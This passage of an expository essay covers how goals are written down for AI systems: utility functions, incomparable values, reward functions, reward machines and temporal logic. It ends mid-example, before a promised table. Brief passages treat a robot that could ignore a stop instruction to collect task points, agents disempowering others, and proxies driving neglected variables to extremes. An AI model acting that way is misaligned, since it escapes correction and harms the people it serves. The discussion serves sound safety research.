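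Each answer narrows the range of possible utility functions, and the machine can often make a good decision long before only one is left. Braziunas and Boutilier use a rule called minimax regret. For each option, the machine works out the most the owner could lose by taking it instead of another option, under any utility function that fits her answers so far. It then picks the option with the smallest maximum loss.

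Suppose the coffee has run out and the robot can offer tea or soup. On a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for coffee, the robot knows from the owner's answers that tea is worth between 0.5 and 0.7 to her, and soup between 0.2 and 0.9. Serving tea could leave her up to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 worse off than serving soup, while serving soup could leave her up to 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 worse off than serving tea, so the robot should serve tea. It could also ask whether she likes soup better than an even chance of coffee or nothing. If she says no, soup is worth less than 0.5. Tea is then certainly better, and the robot can stop asking without learning the exact value of either.

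In the car-rental experiment, the program started with a probability distribution over the possible utilities instead of a range. It always chose the local question with the largest expected improvement in the final choice. After 50 questions, the error in the recommended car's utility had fallen by at least half. Randomly chosen questions reduced it by 20% at best, even after 100. The program took about a second to choose each question, which is fast enough for a live interview.

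But no real customers took part. Braziunas and Boutilier generated 30 random utility functions for each type of starting distribution, and the computer used them to answer the questions accurately and consistently. They also took as given the utilities of the complete outcomes, which are the hardest for people to judge. The experiment therefore shows that the calculations are practical for 378 numbers, but not how well the method works when people hesitate or contradict themselves.

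The program also started with a correct list of the groups. Braziunas and Boutilier consider finding this list a problem of primary importance, but leave it unsolved. If the designer has put "raincoat" and "umbrella" in groups that don't overlap, the interviewer will never ask the owner about them together and so won't learn that she doesn't need both, however carefully she answers.

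## Putting different goods on one scale

The car-rental interview relied on the completeness axiom, under which a customer can always compare two whole cars, even if one is safer and the other cheaper. A designer who gives every outcome a single number accepts the same axiom. The numbers also fix a rate of exchange between any two goods, such as safety and money, even if nobody ever thought about the rate.

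Some public bodies set such rates openly. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, gives the example of the quality-adjusted life year, which Britain's National Health Service uses. This measure multiplies the years a patient gains by a score for their quality. A treatment offering 20 years at 70% quality is worth 14 quality-adjusted years, and one offering 15 years at 90% is worth 13.5. The two would be equal if the second offered about seven more months. Many patients would find this choice hard, and few would say that an extra seven months on the second treatment settles it.

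In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the economist Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. He thought it described real people inaccurately and was hard to accept even as an ideal. The same problem applies to reward functions, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out. Anyone who writes a goal as a reward function has to reject the idea that goods such as happiness and justice might be incomparable.

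### Options that are neither ranked nor equal

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that liberty, equality, mercy and other values have no common measure, a view called value pluralism. Spizzirri infers from it that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. But having many values isn't enough to support this conclusion, because options that embody very different values can still be comparable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes. For example, Mozart was more creative than a very bad sculptor, though music and sculpture have little in common.

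A single scale fails if some options are neither ranked nor equal. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, defends an argument for such cases that goes back to the philosophers Ronald de Sousa and Joseph Raz. She calls it the small-improvement argument, and one of her examples is about taste:

1. You try a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you than the other.
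2. A slightly more fragrant jasmine tastes better than the first jasmine.
3. The more fragrant jasmine still doesn't taste better than the coffee.
4. So the coffee and the first jasmine were not equally good. If they had been, anything better than one would be better than the other.

No utility function fits these judgments. The first requires the coffee and the plain jasmine to have the same number, say 0.6. If the more fragrant jasmine gets 0.61, it ranks above the coffee, which contradicts the third judgment. Chang makes the same point about careers. If a career in law is neither better nor worse than one in philosophy, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary need not make law the better choice.

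Most philosophers who accept this argument conclude that the options are incomparable. Chang thinks they are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". Her argument uses a chain of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and gets slightly worse at each step, ending with the hopeless Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly comparable with Talentlessi. Chang argues that a small change in one respect can't make two comparable people incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the chain, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable", as the sorites paradox exploits the vagueness of "heap". A designer can leave that dispute open, because a single number can't represent either parity or incomparability.

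*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) applies Chang's argument to AI, using the example of a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, with optional whipped cream. One number can only be larger than, smaller than or equal to another, so Goodman concludes that no objective function can represent a choice between options that are on a par. Russell's proposal that machines should learn people's objectives from their choices would fail here too. If Alice takes the pie, an observer can't infer that she likes it at least as much as the sorbet, and she may have had no preference until she chose.

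Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring, which researchers have defined in more than twenty ways. Suppose that half the women who apply for a job are qualified, but 30% of the men are. A program that accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in both groups meets one definition of fairness, equal error rates. But it accepts 45% of the women and 31% of the men, so it fails another, equal acceptance rates.

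Goodman thinks that some of these definitions are on a par. Their conflict doesn't show this, because people often rank goals that they can't achieve together. Goodman accepts that people can commit to one definition and build it into a system. So parity doesn't prevent a designer from writing a single function, but the function will partly reflect a new decision about what matters, which nobody could have learned from her earlier preferences.

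### Ignorance, vagueness and language

Someone who can't rank two options may just not know which is better. Chang used coffee and tea as her example to meet this objection, since it is hard to see how you could be wrong about which one tastes better to you. The philosopher Jeff McMahan told her that the memory of the coffee may fade before you taste the tea, as had happened to him with whiskeys. Chang suggested comparing two dresses side by side instead.

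A sceptic can accept these cases and still say that we just don't know which career or social policy is better. Chang answers with the example of a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' work at length and concludes that neither shows more talent. The committee has positive evidence for this conclusion, so the sceptic needs to explain why careful people keep making the same mistake.

Vagueness is harder to rule out. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "hot" does. In *The small improvement argument*, Espinoza (2008) contends that the argument can't distinguish such cases from real incomparability. The philosopher John Broome claims that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to the principle he relies on, and *Incommensurability and Vagueness* gives a formal model that allows both.

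Another defence of completeness comes from the study of language. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue that all comparatives in ordinary language obey the same rule: if two things can be compared in height or goodness at all, then one is at least as tall, or at least as good, as the other. In a companion paper, they also derive that if *x* is not better than *y*, and *y* is not better than *z*, then *x* is not better than *z*.

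This rule contradicts Chang's judgments about the drinks. The more fragrant jasmine isn't better than the coffee, and the coffee isn't better than the plain jasmine, so under the rule the more fragrant jasmine couldn't be better than the plain one. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to one group of these arguments, which assumes that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. Even if Dorr and colleagues are right about the word "better", and one of two careers must be at least as good as the other, a person may still have no preference between them.

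Each explanation has different consequences for someone who is writing a utility function:

| Explanation | How the coffee and the plain jasmine compare | What a single function would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but the drinker doesn't know which | It could be exactly right, but she couldn't tell |
| Vagueness | No fact settles which of the three relations holds | Draw a sharp line through a borderline case |
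| Incomparability or parity | None of the three relations holds | Add a ranking or an equality that she doesn't accept |

### Eckersley's impossibility argument

Eckersley's subtitle is "why your AGI should not have a utility function", where AGI means an AI with general abilities like a person's. His argument starts from conflicts between moral principles and uses theorems from population ethics, which compares populations that differ in size and welfare. The first such theorem was Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox. Gustaf Arrhenius later proved that every complete ranking of populations has at least one of six unwelcome consequences. One is the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. Another is the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding a few horribly tortured people can be better than adding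 many people whose lives are worth living.

A simpler theorem by Arrhenius uses four conditions:

- Quality: there is an equal population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare, however large.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people with positive welfare doesn't make a population worse.
- Inequality aversion: for any well-off group and any two lower levels of welfare, there is some larger group at the lowest level such that it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to be at the middle level.
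- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.

Suppose that the population in the quality condition is 100 people at welfare 90, and that welfare between 1 and 3 counts as very low. The conditions then lead to a contradiction:

1. A population of 100 people at 91 and a million people at 1 is at least as good as 100 people at 90, by dominance addition.
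2. A population of 1,000,100 people at 2 is at least as good as that, by inequality aversion. (If a million people aren't enough for this condition, we can use a larger number.)
3. A population of 1,000,100 people at 3 is better still, by egalitarian dominance.
4. But 100 people at 90 are at least as good as 1,000,100 people at 3, by quality.

The first three steps imply that the last population is better than the original one, which contradicts the fourth. A function that adds up welfare violates the quality condition, because the total is 3,000,300 for the last population and 9,000 for the original. A function that averages welfare violates dominance addition, because the first step lowers the average from 90 to about 1.

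Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build a system that rejects one of these principles while moral uncertainty is high and there is no political agreement. He concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions should not optimise a complete ranking. Learning the function from people wouldn't help, because a learned function still ranks everything. He proposes that these systems either leave some pairs of outcomes unranked or assign probabilities to different complete rankings.

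This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem alone. The four conditions and transitivity produce the contradiction without completeness, so an incomplete ranking can't satisfy all four conditions either. Eckersley proves that an incomplete ranking must leave at least two of the four comparisons undecided, because any three of them imply that the fourth is false. The designer can therefore reject one condition or suspend judgment on at least two.

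Probabilities have a similar limit. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the chances of violating each must add up to at least 100%, and at least one condition must have a 25% or greater chance of being violated. For a cycle of *n* steps, Eckersley's bound is 1/*n*.

Suspending judgment may still be the wiser choice. If medical software stops at a hard case and calls a doctor, the decision goes to someone who can be held responsible. That is a good reason for caution, but it would apply even if a perfect function existed and we were unsure which one it was. The argument for suspending judgment is also weaker for systems with narrow tasks. A program that schedules hospital scans never has to choose between 100 very happy people and a million people whose lives are barely worth living. Its function might satisfy all four conditions for every choice it faces.

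Eckersley replies that the same tensions already affect small decisions. He says that software for allocating doctors' time trades off some people's length of life against others' quality of life and fertility, but he doesn't work through such a case. He also conjectures that powerful agents with objectives that are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others.

### Sets of utility functions

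The most direct way to represent incomplete preferences is to use several utility functions at once. One option is at least as good as another if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If the functions disagree, the options are unranked. Two functions are enough for Chang's drinks:

| Drink | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.80 | 0.50 |
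| Plain jasmine | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| More fragrant jasmine | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Water | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both functions put the more fragrant jasmine above the plain one, and everything above water. They disagree about coffee and either jasmine, so all three of Chang's judgments hold. (Chang herself thinks that incomplete rankings leave something out, because they don't distinguish parity from incomparability.)

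Aumann showed in 1962 that much of utility theory still holds without completeness, the assumption that a person can rank every pair of options. He used a single function that agrees with every preference the person has. The function also ranks pairs she leaves unranked, so nobody can tell from it which pairs those are. Aumann (1964) corrected another theorem in the theory, which holds only under extra conditions, such as the preferences being defined by a finite number of functions.

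Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that a set of functions can represent the preferences exactly, including the gaps. This works whenever the preferences satisfy the other standard axioms and the possible prizes meet a technical condition, which any finite list of prizes does. The set is essentially unique. For example, adding the average of two of its functions doesn't change the preferences it represents, because whenever both functions rank one option above another, so does their average.

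Such a set can settle more than one might expect. The philosopher Caspar Hare described a choice like the following, in which a slightly better coffee scores 0.85 on the first function and 0.55 on the second:

- Bet X gives the more fragrant jasmine on heads and the better coffee on tails.
- Bet Y gives the ordinary coffee on heads and the plain jasmine on tails.

Both functions give X an expected utility of 0.7 and Y 0.65, so X is the better bet, even though the drink from X and the drink from Y are unranked whichever way the coin lands. Hare agrees that we should take X.

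If several options remain unranked, the designer needs a rule for choosing among them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe two. The first rule drops an option only if another option beats it on every utility function. The second keeps only options that score highest on at least one function. A blend of coffee and tea that scores 0.6 on both functions would be kept under the first rule but dropped under the second.

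Multi-objective methods score each option separately on things like cost, speed and safety. They discard an option if another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The options that remain are called the Pareto frontier. Unlike a set of utility functions, these scores don't have to measure attitudes to risk, so a designer can start from quantities she already knows how to measure.

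### Strict priorities

A designer might instead want one good always to come before another. A strict priority ordering, also called a lexicographic ordering, ranks options by the first good and uses the second only to break exact ties. It ranks every pair of options, so it satisfies completeness. But it violates continuity, because no amount of the second good can make up for the smallest loss of the first, so no single utility function can represent it.

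Benavoli and colleagues explain why giving one goal a very large weight doesn't guarantee that it takes priority. Suppose a robot gets 100 points for obeying an instruction to stop and up to 10 points for each task it finishes. If ignoring the instruction lets it finish 11 more tasks, it can gain 110 points and lose only 100. A larger bonus for obeying raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it, but enough tasks still can.

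An infinite bonus for obedience also fails. An obedient robot would score infinity whether it did a job worth 3 points or one worth 5, so it would have no reason to do the job well. Scoring each outcome with a pair of numbers solves this. The first number is 1 if the robot obeys and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the value of the job. The second number matters only when the first numbers are equal, so (1, 5) beats (1, 3), and both beat (0, 1,000,000).

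Strict priorities work badly when an agent can't be certain of securing the top-priority good. Benavoli and colleagues describe a robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so the robot will never drive to fetch a coffee. The designer could tell it to ignore risks below some threshold, such as one in a billion, but then she has to choose the threshold, and a robot that makes enough trips will eventually kill someone. Benavoli and colleagues think strict priority suits an instruction to shut down much better, because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects.

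### When people have to choose

Researchers who ask people to compare options usually require an answer. Benavoli and colleagues model a person who has two utility functions and must choose between options that she can't rank. She averages the functions, but the weight she gives each one varies a little each time.

With the functions in the table above, she chooses coffee over plain jasmine whenever the first function gets more than half the weight. If the weight varies evenly around a half, she chooses each drink about half the time. A learner that assumes she has only one utility function will treat these reversals as mistakes. Yet her preferences are orderly, and she never chooses the plain jasmine over the more fragrant one. This is a mathematical result about one model of choice, and Benavoli and colleagues didn't test it on people. They suggest a simple remedy, letting people say that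 they can't compare the options.

A system that learns a person's preferences can misinterpret her answer when she says she can't choose between two options. Eckersley notes that existing systems treat this answer either as no information or as a sign that the options are about equally good. An interviewer could check by slightly improving one option and asking again. If the options were equal, she should now prefer the improved one. If she still can't choose, they weren't equal, though she may have a preference she doesn't know about rather than no preference.

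### How to pick without a ranking

Spizzirri argues that multi-objective methods "defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it", because a system still has to pick one option from the Pareto frontier when it acts. A robot that can't rank coffee and tea, for example, still has to serve something. Of the three ways to pick, he thinks that using a hidden weighting brings back the single scale, picking arbitrarily gives up on aligning the system with human values, and asking a person is impractical for large numbers of decisions.

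The economist Amartya Sen answers that a choice can be justified without being the best, as long as no available option is better. Raz similarly holds that if there are good reasons for both options, either choice is justified. Hsieh (2007) argues that even people who think a justified choice must rest on a comparison can accept this. If the owner would be content with coffee or tea, a robot that flips a coin to choose between them still acts in line with her values.

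Flipping a coin between unranked options also doesn't implicitly weight them. A robot that gave the two functions equal weight would be indifferent between coffee and plain jasmine, but it would switch to the more fragrant jasmine once that was available. A robot that flips a coin would still serve coffee half the time.

Spizzirri's objection is stronger for decisions that affect many people. His example is a content moderation system that has to balance freedom of expression against users' safety. If it settles every close case in favour of safety, somebody ought to defend that priority. If it picks at random, it may delete one person's post and leave up an identical one. Asking a person about each post is impractical, but people can decide on a general policy. That policy will include a weighting, at least for the cases it covers, but the people who chose it can explain it and revise it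 when it works badly.

### Trades to a worse option

Incomplete preferences may also let an agent trade its way to something worse. Suppose a robot has the more fragrant jasmine and somebody offers coffee in exchange. Neither is better, so the robot may accept. Somebody then offers plain jasmine for the coffee, and it may accept again, which leaves it with a drink that both functions rank below the one it started with. If it then pays a little to get the more fragrant jasmine back, it ends up with its original drink and less money.

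An agent whose preferences form a loop has to accept each trade in the money pump, because it prefers what it is offered. A robot with incomplete preferences may accept or refuse each trade, so the money pump objection applies only if nothing stops it from accepting them all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies, using the example of a woman who keeps switching between careers in music and law. Hsieh points out that a career needs commitment, so someone who keeps switching has misunderstood what makes either career worth having. Broome thinks she may switch to a worse career in music if she now rejects her earlier choice, and that her position is puzzling only if she endorses both choices at once. Chang answers that committing to one of two options on a par creates a new reason to stay with it.

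These replies suit careers better than drinks, but a designer can cover both by programming a robot to refuse any option that every function ranks below something it has already given up. The robot can then trade the more fragrant jasmine for coffee, but not the coffee for plain jasmine. If the robot has the full list of offers in advance, it doesn't need this rule, because it can compare whole sequences of trades and reject any that ends with a worse drink than it could have kept.

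When the offers come as a surprise, the robot has to remember what it gave up. Two robots with the same functions and the same cup of coffee may respond differently to an offer of plain jasmine, because one of them used to have something better. Remembering lets the robot avoid the bad trades, but its choices can no longer depend only on its present situation.

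## Turning the goal into rewards over time

If a robot remembers which drinks it has given up, its choices depend on its history. This dependence is awkward in reinforcement learning, where designers usually have to state a goal as a reward for each step.

Rewarding each step takes far fewer numbers than assigning a utility to every complete history of the robot's activity. Suppose the robot can be in 10 situations and has 4 possible actions in each. A reward for every combination of situation and action takes 40 numbers. Utilities for every history of 20 steps could take up to 40^20 numbers, or about 10^32, because each history is a sequence of 20 such combinations.

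Rewards for single steps also make planning easier, because the robot doesn't have to compare whole histories. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) note that these rewards suit dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a situation from the next reward and the value of the situation that follows. If delivering coffee earns 50 and each minute subtracts 1, then being one minute from delivery is worth 49 and being two minutes away is worth 48.

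Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. Bowling and colleagues quote this proposal, known as the reward hypothesis.

A reward is Markov if it depends only on the latest step, meaning the state the agent was in, what it did and the state that followed. Such a reward can take earlier events into account only if the state records them. If the state doesn't record whether the owner has already had coffee, the reward is the same for her fifth cup as for her first.

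A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Abel and Ho compare rewards to the words of a language, whose meaning is the ranking of behaviour they produce. Two different reward functions can therefore express the same goal. For example, a robot that earns 50 points only for delivering a cup may take a long time to discover that it should pick one up, so the designer might add 5 points for picking up the cup. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to add such hints without changing the best behaviour. In the simplest version, the designer gives each state a score and adds the change in score to the reward for each step. If holding a cup scores 5 and not holding one scores 0, the robot gains 5 when it picks up a cup and loses 5 when it lets go, so the hints cancel out over a delivery. Without the loss, the robot could collect points forever by repeatedly picking up the cup and putting it down.

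### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish what a task is from how a designer expresses it to a learner. Their designer, Alice, has a task in mind and writes a reward function for a learning agent, Bob. They consider three ways in which Alice might define the task:

- A set of acceptable policies. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. Alice accepts any policy in the set and wants Bob to avoid all the others.
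- An ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. For example, Alice might want Bob to reach a goal safely in under 30 steps, or otherwise to reach a halfway point in under 20.

They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their proof uses an environment with two states and two actions. We can picture a robot that alternates between the living room and the bedroom, and opens or shuts the window on each visit. Its choice doesn't affect where it goes next, and the state records only which room it is in.

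Suppose the owner wants fresh air. She is equally happy with either window open or both, but doesn't want both shut. Three of the four policies should then be equally good, and the fourth should be worse. Let *L*(open) be the total reward the robot collects in the living room if it always opens the window there, and define *L*(shut) similarly, with *B*(open) and *B*(shut) for the bedroom. The robot's route is the same under every policy, so the value of a policy is the sum of its totals for the two rooms.

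1. Opening both windows must be as good as opening only the one in the living room, so *L*(open) + *B*(open) = *L*(open) + *B*(shut). Therefore *B*(open) = *B*(shut).
2. Opening both must also be as good as opening only the one in the bedroom, so *L*(open) = *L*(shut).
3. Shutting both is worth *L*(shut) + *B*(shut), which now equals the value of every other policy.

Any Markov reward that makes the three good policies equally good therefore makes the bad one just as good.

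Abel and colleagues point out that Alice can avoid this problem if she only needs the good policies to score higher than the bad one. She could give a point for each window the robot opens. But the robot would then prefer two open windows to one, and might put off useful work to open the second.

Even this weaker version fails if the owner wants exactly one window open, to avoid a draught. Opening the bedroom window would have to raise the total when the living-room window is shut and lower it when the living-room window is open. The raincoat example had the same problem, but with a separate weight for each attribute instead of each step. The designer can solve it by including in the state whether the other window is open.

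Another example is an agent on a grid that may choose any direction but must always move in that direction. No Markov reward can express this rule if the state contains only the agent's position.

Other tasks can't be expressed as rewards because they favor one of two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Both policies earn the same reward under any reward function. Bowling and colleagues reply that these policies have identical outcomes, so a preference about outcomes can't distinguish them either. An owner may still care what her robot would do in a fire, even if there never is one. A reward function can express this concern if the training environment includes some chance of a fire.

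Abel and colleagues also tested how common inexpressible tasks are. For each setting, they generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Some of the sets were inexpressible in nearly every setting, and the proportion rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Such tasks therefore occur outside specially built examples. However, people's goals are not random sets of policies, so they may be easier or harder to express.

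### Finding the reward when there is one

Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient method for finding a suitable reward function or determining that none exists. They tested it on a small grid where an agent had to reach a flag without touching a fire, and 35% of its moves slipped sideways. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. The agent learned a slightly different policy from the usual reward of 1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, but it quickly learned an acceptable one from the reward that the method produced.

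But Alice has to supply the acceptable policies. With 20 states and four actions there are 4^20 policies, or about 1.1 trillion. She must also know which environment Bob will be in, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

*MLREF* (2026) uses language models to write rewards. It describes reward design as a search for the reward function that trains the policy with the best score on a "fitness function". The search can't begin without a way to score behaviour. Both methods translate a goal that somebody has already made exact.

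### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories instead of policies. If a reward may depend on the whole history, the four utility axioms are enough because, as mentioned earlier, each step's reward can be the utility it adds:

*r* = *u*(history plus step) − *u*(history)

Suppose a robot may promise a guest coffee before it serves a drink, and the owner has these utilities:

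| | Serves coffee | Serves tea |
|---|---|---|
| No promise | 3 | 4 |
| After promising coffee | 3 | 0 |

If nothing has any utility until the robot serves the drink, the formula gives a reward of 4 for serving tea when there was no promise and 0 when there was one. A Markov reward can't differ between these two cases if the state doesn't record the promise.

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal *γ*-indifference. It says that each step *t* has a discount *γ* between 0 and 1 such that, for any two gambles over histories A and B, the agent is indifferent between these two mixtures:

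- "*t*, then A" with probability 1/(1 + *γ*), and B otherwise
- "*t*, then B" with probability 1/(1 + *γ*), and A otherwise

In symbols, with ~ for indifference:

1/(1 + *γ*) (*t*·A) + *γ*/(1 + *γ*) B ~ 1/(1 + *γ*) (*t*·B) + *γ*/(1 + *γ*) A

If *γ* is 1, both mixtures are coin flips. Either way the agent has an even chance of A or B and an even chance of going through *t*, and it must not care which of the two futures *t* delays. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires that

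*u*(*t*, then A) − *u*(*t*, then B) = *γ* × [*u*(A) − *u*(B)]

So a step can preserve, weaken or remove a preference about the future, but can't reverse it. The promise, however, reverses the preference between coffee and tea. If A is serving coffee, B is serving tea and *t* is the promise, the left side is 3 − 0 = 3 and the bracket on the right is 3 − 4 = −1, so *γ* would have to be −3.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward and a discount for each step can represent them. They also published a computer-checked version of the theorem.

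Rewards can express more goals if the discount can vary. In the fresh-air example, the designer can give 1 point for opening a window and set the discount after that step to 0, so that later rewards don't count. After shutting a window, the discount is 1. Opening either window or both is then worth 1, and shutting both is worth 0, as the owner wanted. But once the robot has opened a window, nothing that happens afterwards affects its total reward, not even a fire. Varying the discount also doesn't help if the owner wants exactly one window open, because opening the first window reverses her preference about the second.

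The more general solution is to put the relevant part of the past into the state. If the state includes "coffee promised", a Markov reward can give 0 for serving tea. But the designer has to know in advance which past events matter, and each yes-or-no fact she adds doubles the number of states. The reward hypothesis is true of any goal that satisfies the four utility axioms if the state may hold the entire past, but if the state is already fixed, it fails for some ordinary goals, such as keeping a promise.

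### Caution, priorities and running totals

If the designer dislikes risk, the best action can also depend on the past. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. The designer scores a policy by its average total reward minus three times the variance of that total. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, which scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first number gives a total of 1 every time, which scores 1, so the agent should choose 0 if it has already received 1.

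Bowling and colleagues trace this to the fifth axiom and propose a richer state. A reward can then produce the right behaviour, but the designer's ranking also violates independence. She prefers a total of 2 to a total of 1, yet prefers a guaranteed 1 to an even chance of 1 or 2. No reward function can reproduce that ranking, whatever the state contains.

Two studies extend the theory in other directions. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops the continuity axiom but keeps the other four. Each step's reward is then a list of numbers. The agent adds up each number across steps and compares the totals in strict order of priority. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a running total to the state. Abel and Ho explain that this allows goals such as keeping a total within a range. An owner who wants between two and four cups a day has such a goal,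 because whether she wants another depends on how many she has had.

### Temporal logic and reward machines

Designers can also describe the whole history they want in linear temporal logic. This adds operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". With □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually", keeping promises is

□(promises coffee → ◇ serves coffee)

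which means that whenever the robot promises coffee, it serves coffee at some later point. The formula sets no deadline, so a robot that serves the coffee next year satisfies it. A robot that never promises anything satisfies it too. And because a formula is either true or false of a history, breaking one promise is as bad as breaking a hundred.

A reward machine can make finer distinctions. It has a finite number of internal states, and each event produces a reward and may move the machine to another state. This one reproduces the owner's utilities for the first drink served:

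| Machine's state | Event | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing promised | Robot promises coffee | 0 | Coffee promised |
| Nothing promised | Robot serves coffee | 3 | Nothing promised |
| Nothing promised | Robot serves tea | 4 | Nothing promised |
| Coffee promised | Robot serves coffee | 3 | Nothing promised |
| Coffee promised | Robot serves tea | 0 | Coffee promised |

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that a reward machine keeps just enough memory to make the reward Markov again, so standard learning algorithms work. The designer doesn't need to include the whole past.

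An ordinary reward machine has finite memory. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) notes that such machines are unsuitable for tasks that involve counting, and proposes a more powerful version. If there are never more than 12 guests, a designer who wants one cup for each guest can use an ordinary machine with a state for each possible number of cups still to serve. If the number of guests has no upper limit, no finite machine is enough.

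### Comparing seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating objectives. They count one as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They settled all 289 ordered pairs. Five of the methods can each express a ranking that the other four can't:

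| Method | How it scores a policy | A goal that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic | The chance that a formula is true | Never drop a cup |
| Reward machines | Total discounted reward, with a finite memory | Keep promises, and otherwise serve the better drink |
| Limit-average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Serve as many cups per day as possible, indefinitely |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | Total reward, adjusted for how the policy spreads its choices over actions | Patrol the house without being predictable |
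| Outer nonlinear rewards | Any function of the expected total reward | Have at least a 50% chance of success, with no credit for more |

The goal "never drop a cup" shows how temporal logic and reward machines differ. A robot with a one-in-a-million chance of dropping a cup at each step will almost certainly drop one eventually, so under temporal logic it scores 0 over an unlimited run, while a perfect robot scores 1. If a reward machine instead subtracts 1 for the first dropped cup, with a discount of 0.99 per step, the imperfect robot loses about 0.0001 on average. Subramani and colleagues prove that under a reward machine, tiny changes to a policy always make tiny changes to its score.

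Temporal logic is worse at expressing degrees of success. In a kitchen where nothing happens by chance, an owner may rank a robot that always brings coffee above one that always brings tea, and both above one that brings nothing. A single formula gives each robot 0 or 1, so it can't rank all three.

One of the 17 methods is to list the desired ranking of policies directly. This can express any ranking by definition, but the designer has to rank every policy herself. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive methods are generally intractable to optimise. They also assume a constant discount and policies that depend only on the current state, so some of their comparisons might differ for an agent with memory.

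### Exact formulas still need settled meanings

A formula in temporal logic is as exact as a utility function, so the designer still has to define words like "coffee" exactly. The logic only supplies exact meanings for words like "always" and "eventually".

The agent also needs a way to tell when its terms apply. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) describes this as a labelling function that specifies which propositions are true in each state. In practice the labels come from imperfect detectors, and a machine with a memory can carry an error forward. Suppose a robot's speech detector has a 1% chance at each step of reporting a promise that nobody made. After 100 steps, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and the robot may then serve coffee to a guest who wanted tea. The paper proposes that the agent take its uncertainty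 about the labels into account.

Researchers increasingly use language models to translate instructions into temporal logic. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a robot's language model must infer that "blue one" means a blue sofa, and a mistake gives the planner a different task. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) measures a translator's accuracy as the probability that its formula is equivalent to the one the user intended, because a well-formed formula can still specify the wrong task.

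The sentence itself may have more than one structure. "Serve coffee or tea and cake" could mean that cake comes with whichever drink is served, or that it comes only with tea. A robot that brings coffee alone satisfies only the second reading. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes keeping such readings separate instead of picking one during parsing. The designer can then see a formula for each reading, but she still has to choose between them or decide how much weight to give each.

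## What an optimiser does with an incomplete function

A designer will probably leave something out of her goal, whether she writes it as weights, rewards or a formula. How much the omission matters depends on how hard the machine optimises. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) quotes Russell's explanation that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can change, the system will often set the others "to extreme values". If people care about one of the omitted variables, the result may be very bad.

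This happens because the things people care about usually compete for time, energy and money. If a machine's utility function leaves out one of the things people care about, the machine can score higher by taking resources away from it and using them for something the function includes.

### Speed and care

Suppose that a robot has ten units of effort to divide between speed, *s*, and care, *c*. The true value of its work is √*s* + √*c*, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The designer forgets about care and tells the robot to maximise √*s*. This is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. The robot starts with two units on speed and gradually moves effort over from care:

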